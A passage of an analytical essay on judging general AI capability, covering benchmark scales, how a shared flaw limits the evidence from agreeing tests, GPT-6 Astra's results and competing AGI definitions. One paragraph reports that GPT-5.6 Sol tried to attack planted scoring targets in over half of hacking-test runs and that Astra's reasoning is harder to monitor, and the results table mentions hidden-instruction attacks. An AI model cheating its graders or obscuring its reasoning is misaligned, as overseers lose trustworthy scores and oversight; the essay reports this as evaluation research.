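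The drop to 0.75 was mainly due to the reasoning models, for which AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 lower than on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and expect predictions to improve with a more varied collection. That is plausible, but they did not test it here. The collection also consists of written questions, few of which require a model to act and adapt, so the method's success on unfamiliar benchmarks doesn't show that it could predict success on a two-week software project.

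Good predictions don't show that there are 18 separate abilities, since Zhou and colleagues got comparable results with only the six most useful scales. GPT-4o also made all the ratings in the preprint, the kind of shared method Campbell and Fiske warned about. If it tends to rate any difficult-looking question high on everything, the scales will overlap for that reason alone. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tried DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model as raters. These models could share GPT-4o's biases, so human ratings of a larger sample would be a stronger check.

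### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used to extend METR's horizons, places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives its formula:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply that benchmark separates models of similar capability. $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model whose capability is two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88% on it, and a model whose capability is one unit below scores 27%.

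A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the known scores. Lewis counts about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks. The index can still compare two models with no test in common if other models link them. If model A beats B on one test and B beats C on another, the computer can place A above C.

Epoch AI's scale is useful for following progress over several years, because no single benchmark stays informative for that long. But Epoch AI assumes from the start that one scale can describe ability on all the tests. A model that is strong at coding and weak at law gets a score somewhere in between, which depends on how many coding tests are in the collection.

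Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up, using the index and three other measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted the rest.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures but not on WeirdML. On those three, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. All three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that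 recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its rate of progress would be hard to detect.

### Steps of unknown size

Lewis objects that a claim about speed needs a scale on which every step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. The zero and the numbers on the Epoch index are arbitrary. GPT-5's value changed from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. An arbitrary scale alone is not a problem, since Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zeros and both measure warming well.

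The size of the steps between models is a bigger problem, because it depends on the choice of curve. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 98.2% on a benchmark. With the logistic curve, their estimated abilities are about 0, 2 and 4, so progress looks steady. With the cumulative normal curve, which is also S-shaped, they are about 0, 1.18 and 2.10, so progress seems to have slowed. The order of the models is the same with both curves.

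Lewis regards this effect as fairly minor for the index, because the choice of curve affects the details but not the broad trend. He is more worried about the benchmarks. People design new ones to separate current models, and those released from 2024 onwards separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of them also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. Steady progress could then look like a speed-up because the tests had moved towards the models' strengths.

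Lewis thinks METR's time horizon, which seems to provide independent confirmation, may have the same fault. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while the longer ones need many correct actions in a row. If a model improves from 97% to 98% on each action, its success rate rises by one percentage point on a one-step task but from 40% to 55% on a 30-step task. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore appear to improve faster as it moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

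We also can't treat hours of time horizon as units of capability. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Almost nobody believes that, and METR doesn't present the horizon as a measure of general capability.

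Lewis admits that his explanation of the speed-up is far from proven. Whether he is right doesn't affect rankings much, because a model with a clearly higher index value is probably better at most of what the benchmarks test. The steady trend on WeirdML fits both his explanation and Epoch AI's suggestion that developers haven't trained for such tasks, so it isn't enough to decide between them. A fixed test that was easy enough for the models of 2022 and hard enough for those of 2026, in a subject that developers hadn't targeted, would provide much better evidence. Epoch AI says that a shortage of benchmarks with such a wide range of difficulty limits its analysis.

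## How much agreement between designs adds

A model might pass one test because of a shortcut or a leaked question, but shortcuts and leaks are less likely to explain a pass on five tests that use different methods. Such tests are unlikely to share the same error, so agreement between them, called convergence, strengthens a claim of general capability. The more likely it is that one fault affects all the tests, the less their agreement strengthens the claim.

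### Five passes and one shared flaw

Suppose a generally capable system always passes five tests: new tasks, secret tasks, learning speed, long projects and calibration. A narrow system passes each with probability 0.2. If its results on the five tests are independent, it passes all five with probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. The general system is therefore 3,125 times as likely to pass all five ($1/0.00032$).

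Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets the narrow system pass them all. Its chance of five passes becomes

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5 \approx 0.1003$$

and the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. Someone who gave the system a 10% chance of being generally capable before the tests would be 99.7% sure after five independent passes, but only about 53% sure if the shared flaw is possible.

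| Tests passed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 3,125 |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw | 4.8 | 20 | 56 | 86 | 97 |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, the fourth and fifth tests add almost nothing. If the chance is $f$, the ratio cannot exceed $1/f$, however many tests the system passes. Nobody knows $f$ for AI tests, but the table shows that once a system has passed three or four tests, testers gain more by making a shared flaw less likely than by adding another test.

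The calculation also compares only two kinds of system. A third kind might do well at nearly any task whose result a computer can check and badly at everything else. If all five tests use such tasks, this system passes them about as often as a generally capable one, so five passes aren't evidence for one over the other. Telling them apart requires tasks whose results a computer can't check.

### When agreement is suspicious

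Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analysed the same problem in police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). In their example, a witness at an unbiased line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make us 95% sure of guilt.

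Beyond some point, more agreement lowers the probability of guilt. Ten witnesses who each recognise a guilty man about half the time would hardly ever all pick him, so if they all do, it is more likely that the line-up was biased. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who all agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do.

The same can happen with AI tests. Suppose a general system passes each test 80% of the time and a narrow one 20%, and there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets any system pass each one 90% of the time. Five passes favour the system being general by about 6 to 1, while four passes and a failure favour it by about 10 to 1. The failure is some evidence that the system is narrow, but it also makes the flaw less likely, and the second effect is larger.

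Testers can look for such a flaw directly by giving all five tests to a system they know to be narrow. If the system passes most of them, something is wrong with the tests.

### Two ways for tests to differ

Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish between evidence from sources that could be wrong for different reasons and evidence about different consequences of a claim. Two laboratories that run ARC-AGI-3 with their own software test the same ability but are unlikely to make the same mistake. If one laboratory runs a mathematics test and a coding test in the same harness, the tests cover different subjects, but a bug in the harness could spoil both results.

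In the simple cases compared, sources with separate reasons for error always gave stronger support, but testing different consequences sometimes gave weaker support, even when the source was probably reliable.

A small example with their formulas shows how approval of two different projects can be weaker evidence of general capability than two approvals of the same project. Suppose a generally capable system has a 50% chance of finishing each of two hard projects, and a narrow system can't finish either. The same grader marks everything. There is a 90% chance that the grader is reliable, a 5% chance that it approves everything and a 5% chance that it rejects everything. If it approves the same project twice, the approvals favour the general system by 10 to 1. If it approves both projects, they favour it by only 5.5 to 1, because a general system would finish both only a quarter of the time,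 while a grader that approves everything would always approve both.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the value of varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticizes their model and earlier work for treating an unreliable source as completely uninformative. A flawed benchmark usually still provides some information, so the exceptions may matter less in practice. For AI tests, their result is a reason to change the grader, the harness and the people running the test before adding another subject.

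### Flaws that AI tests share

The most common flaw these designs share is probably that they use tasks that are easy to grade. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and most of METR's tasks differ a great deal, but in all of them a program can check whether the system succeeded. Good results on all three are therefore weak evidence of how well a system does work whose quality people have to judge.

Developers can also train models on checkable tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model received "targeted training for professional environments". Such training may well teach real skills, but if it raises scores on several office benchmarks at once, those scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

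The harness is a third source of shared error. A fault in it, or a helpful feature that ordinary users don't have, can affect every test that uses the harness.

When one developer reports most of the results, its choices affect them all. OpenAI reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. On a coding test called FrontierCode, it gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says it didn't optimise this instruction for the test, and most of it is ordinary good advice.

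Developers also make mistakes when they test their own models. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on health questions in its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 19 days after the launch because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. The corrected score on the harder professional version is 64.7%, up from 63.4% in the launch announcement. The difference is small, but a mistake in software that many tests share could have a much larger effect.

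An agent that cheats could get past several scorers in the same way. OpenAI tested for this by giving models very hard hacking tasks and planting a second "flag", a piece of text that normally proves success, in the surrounding test software. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to attack the planted targets in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs. This makes cheating a less likely explanation of Astra's scores, but the test covered only two planted services. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so reviewers might miss cheating they would have noticed in the older model.

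### GPT-6 Astra, one design at a time

Most of the designs have at least one result for Astra. Several come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model in the week after its launch. Some of the firm's results use Elo, a rating scale from chess on which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. The hallucination rate in the table comes from AA-Omniscience.

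| Design | Result | Test conditions | Who ran it | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 39.0% on exploits for software flaws from June to August 2026 (Sol: 5.5%) | No production safeguards | OpenAI | Recall of older exploits |
| Unsolved problems | 2 of 68 Erdős conjectures | One attempt each, $300 limit | Epoch AI | Copying a known proof |
| Secret tasks | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Corrected set; OpenAI had many of the original problems | Reported by OpenAI | Recall of published answers |
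| Learning speed | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness or Provider Adapter | ARC Prize | Blind search; memory of these games |
| Long projects | About 90 Elo points above Sol on AA-Briefcase | Multi-week projects, thousands of files | Artificial Analysis | Gains limited to short questions |
| Time horizon | Not checked | | METR | |
| Declining to guess | Hallucination rate of 51% (Sol: 92%) | Maximum effort | Artificial Analysis | Always answering, even when wrong |
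| Stated confidence | | | | |
| Attacks with hidden instructions | 8.5% succeed within 15 attempts (Sol: 27.0%) | 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | Easy hijacking |
| Search for failures on ordinary tasks | | | | |

Someone may have run the tests missing from the table, but the gaps matter because they cover two of the best ways to expose a shared flaw. A search like the one against KataGo could reveal simple tasks that Astra can't do. The attacks in the table instead hide instructions in a web page or document and test whether the model obeys them, so they measure safety more than competence.

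The calibration evidence is also partial, because it doesn't show whether the model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra scores 44 on AA-Omniscience at high effort. Its accuracy rose by 4 points while its hallucination rate fell to 51%, so it didn't improve merely by refusing more questions. But when it didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about as often as it declined.

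The AA-Briefcase result shows only how Astra and Sol compare with each other. On the usual Elo scale, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of comparisons, so Astra's projects were usually better than Sol's. Both models' projects could still have been too poor for a client to accept.

The table is therefore much weaker evidence than five independent passes would be. Several results are far from a pass, and nearly all the strong ones come from tasks with a clear answer. Still, the results make some narrow explanations hard to believe. A model that only remembered old questions wouldn't have learned dozens of secret games, and a model trained only for games wouldn't have solved research-level mathematics.

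### Where the results clash

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, but 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI made the new version because exposure to the old flaws might have inflated scores. The drop could be due to recall of the old flaws or to harder new tasks. Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, so Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. If Astra's lead had come from better recall, it should have shrunk, although the 100% ceiling may have hidden part of its lead on the old test. Running both versions on a model that predates both sets of flaws would help separate recall from difficulty, as a similar check did for GSM1k.

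Artificial Analysis got opposite results from two tests of office work. Astra rated about 90 Elo points above Sol on AA-Briefcase but about 45 below it on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Astra took 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. A tester could tell it to keep checking and improving its work until it had used 45 turns, then see whether its rating recovered. The appearance of its work may also have lowered its rating, because its presentation rating fell on AA-Briefcase too, even though its analysis improved. A tester could check this by giving graders plain text.

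Astra also leads Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 97.6% to 87.8%, but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam, 57.2% to 65.0%. Fable 5.1 may know more facts, since it has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience. But both models could use tools on the exam, so Fable 5.1 may also have been better at looking things up. To see which explanation fits, researchers could rate each question for the knowledge and reasoning it demands, as Zhou and colleagues did, and repeat the exam without tools.

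Even the gap between Sol and Astra depends on the mix of tests. The two models are 0.3 points apart on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and 6 points apart on the version in use a week after the launch. Running the old and new parts of the index separately would show which tests account for the difference.

The most important disagreement for judging general capability is between near-perfect scores on games and OpenAI's 46% success rate on its own short research tasks. The research records don't isolate Astra's results, and some requests may have been impossible. The games' clear feedback may also explain part of the gap. Testers could stop the games from showing when a level is complete, or add a reliable checker to a sample of research tasks. If the gap then narrowed, feedback would explain part of it.

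### The case that the evidence already suffices

Seven months before Astra's release, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). Johnson, writing for their university, explains that general intelligence, as they define it, requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either.

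They sort the evidence into levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest includes ordinary conversation. In one study by other researchers at the same university, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They argue that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

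This argument relies on agreement between different kinds of tests, so a flaw they share could undermine it. If models passed published expert tests but failed new ones of the same difficulty, the case for the second level would fail. Results on new contest problems and secret mathematics problems have mostly supported Chen and colleagues on this point. It would count against them if a systematic search found many simple tasks that nearly everyone can do but models can't.

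Evidence of slow learning would not, because of how they define intelligence. In a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took one year. François Chollet's definition makes that difference in learning speed central. Another reader, Daniel Story, objects that they start from the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then call it human-centred bias to demand abilities that involve a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

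The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises a deeper objection in the same comments. A huge look-up table could in principle give the right reply to every typed question, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Astra's results can't have come from such a table, because nobody could have stored every possible game in advance. But Maudlin's main point is that we should use everything we know about how a system produces its answers. In terms of probabilities, he starts with lower odds that a machine is intelligent than that a person is. Evidence that favours intelligence by 10 to 1 raises a starting probability of 50% to about 91%, but raises one of 1% to only about 9%.

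### Replies about performance and mechanism

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that performance on tasks, even many tasks, isn't enough for general intelligence. They think current systems miss three standards: robustness across environments, reliable generalization to new situations, and goal-directed behaviour without constant human help.

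All three standards are at least partly testable. Astra's success with unfamiliar games, which came after they wrote, is evidence on the second. Their complaint that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning has become weaker, though agents' failures at work still support it. To change their conclusion, a system would have to set and pursue its own intermediate goals for weeks, in several fields, without anyone adapting it to each one. It would also have to keep succeeding when conditions changed.

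Some of their other evidence is less useful. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but a forecast about the economy isn't a measurement of what a system can do.

They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs are new to them, but this doesn't show that they reason abstractly. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same ratings as people but stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people became more cautious. But this example also shows how better tests can help, because measuring confidence revealed a difference that the ratings didn't show.

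Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that the known mechanism of language models is enough to explain their behaviour, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain. No test score could meet this standard, and any working machine would fail it, because its mechanism produces whatever it does. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, also disputes how much we know, and Johnson quotes him as saying that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

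### Why ARC Prize doesn't claim AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test only a small part of that.

The foundation says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It looks for things that people can learn but AI can't, and builds a new test when systems master the old one. Its conclusion would therefore be most likely to change if a series of thorough searches found no such gap.

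This approach is sensible, but the next test must still compare systems fairly with people. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improving systems. Most people have never made an important invention, so a system that failed a test of innovation might still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can.

### Scoring a profile of abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching or exceeding the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Marcus is one of the co-authors. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores, and give each ability 10 points:

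| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are out of date, so 57% isn't an estimate for Astra. The profile is also more informative than the total. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it might be unable to learn a job. The total also depends on the choice to weight abilities equally, and the same system would get a different total if memory were worth 30 points instead of 10.

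Full marks on all ten abilities in the profile would count as AGI, so it is clear what evidence would change the conclusion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems in the 2025 study fail because the definition requires parity across the whole profile. The paper also finds the definition unclear about whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

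Memory raises another question of definition. In OpenAI's coding software, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities instead of tasks that a system might solve by compensating for a weakness. Applying that standard to Astra requires a judgment, which test scores can't provide, about whether searchable notes are a form of memory or a way around the lack of it.

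### Giving up on generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the goal of building general AI. They argue that people, too, are specialized, in tasks that mattered for survival. In their view, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant only compared with other humans, since ordinary computer programs beat him. They therefore reject the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which calls human abilities general.

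Their alternative is a system that can learn to beat people at any important task people do, and can also learn important tasks people can't do. They would measure how fast it adapts to new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to this, so Astra's results would count as progress for them too, even if they refused to call it generality.

Part of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument is an empirical prediction that specialised systems will outperform general ones, because no system has unlimited resources. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem covers even problems with no pattern, so it doesn't rule out one system being very good at the problems people care about. A better test would give a general model and a set of specialised ones the same total computing budget for training and use. If the general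 model matched the specialists in most fields, Goldfeder and colleagues would lose their main practical reason for preferring specialisation.

### The same facts, different verdicts

Suppose a future system has broad, expert-level knowledge from its training and can learn any task that a person can learn in a day, just as fast. But it forgets each day's learning overnight and keeps no notes. Chen and colleagues could still call it generally intelligent, since they ask for breadth and depth. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it a score of at most 90%. It would fall short of ARC Prize's definition, because it could never learn a new language that takes people months. More tests of this system wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since everyone could already accept the same results and disagree only about the definition.
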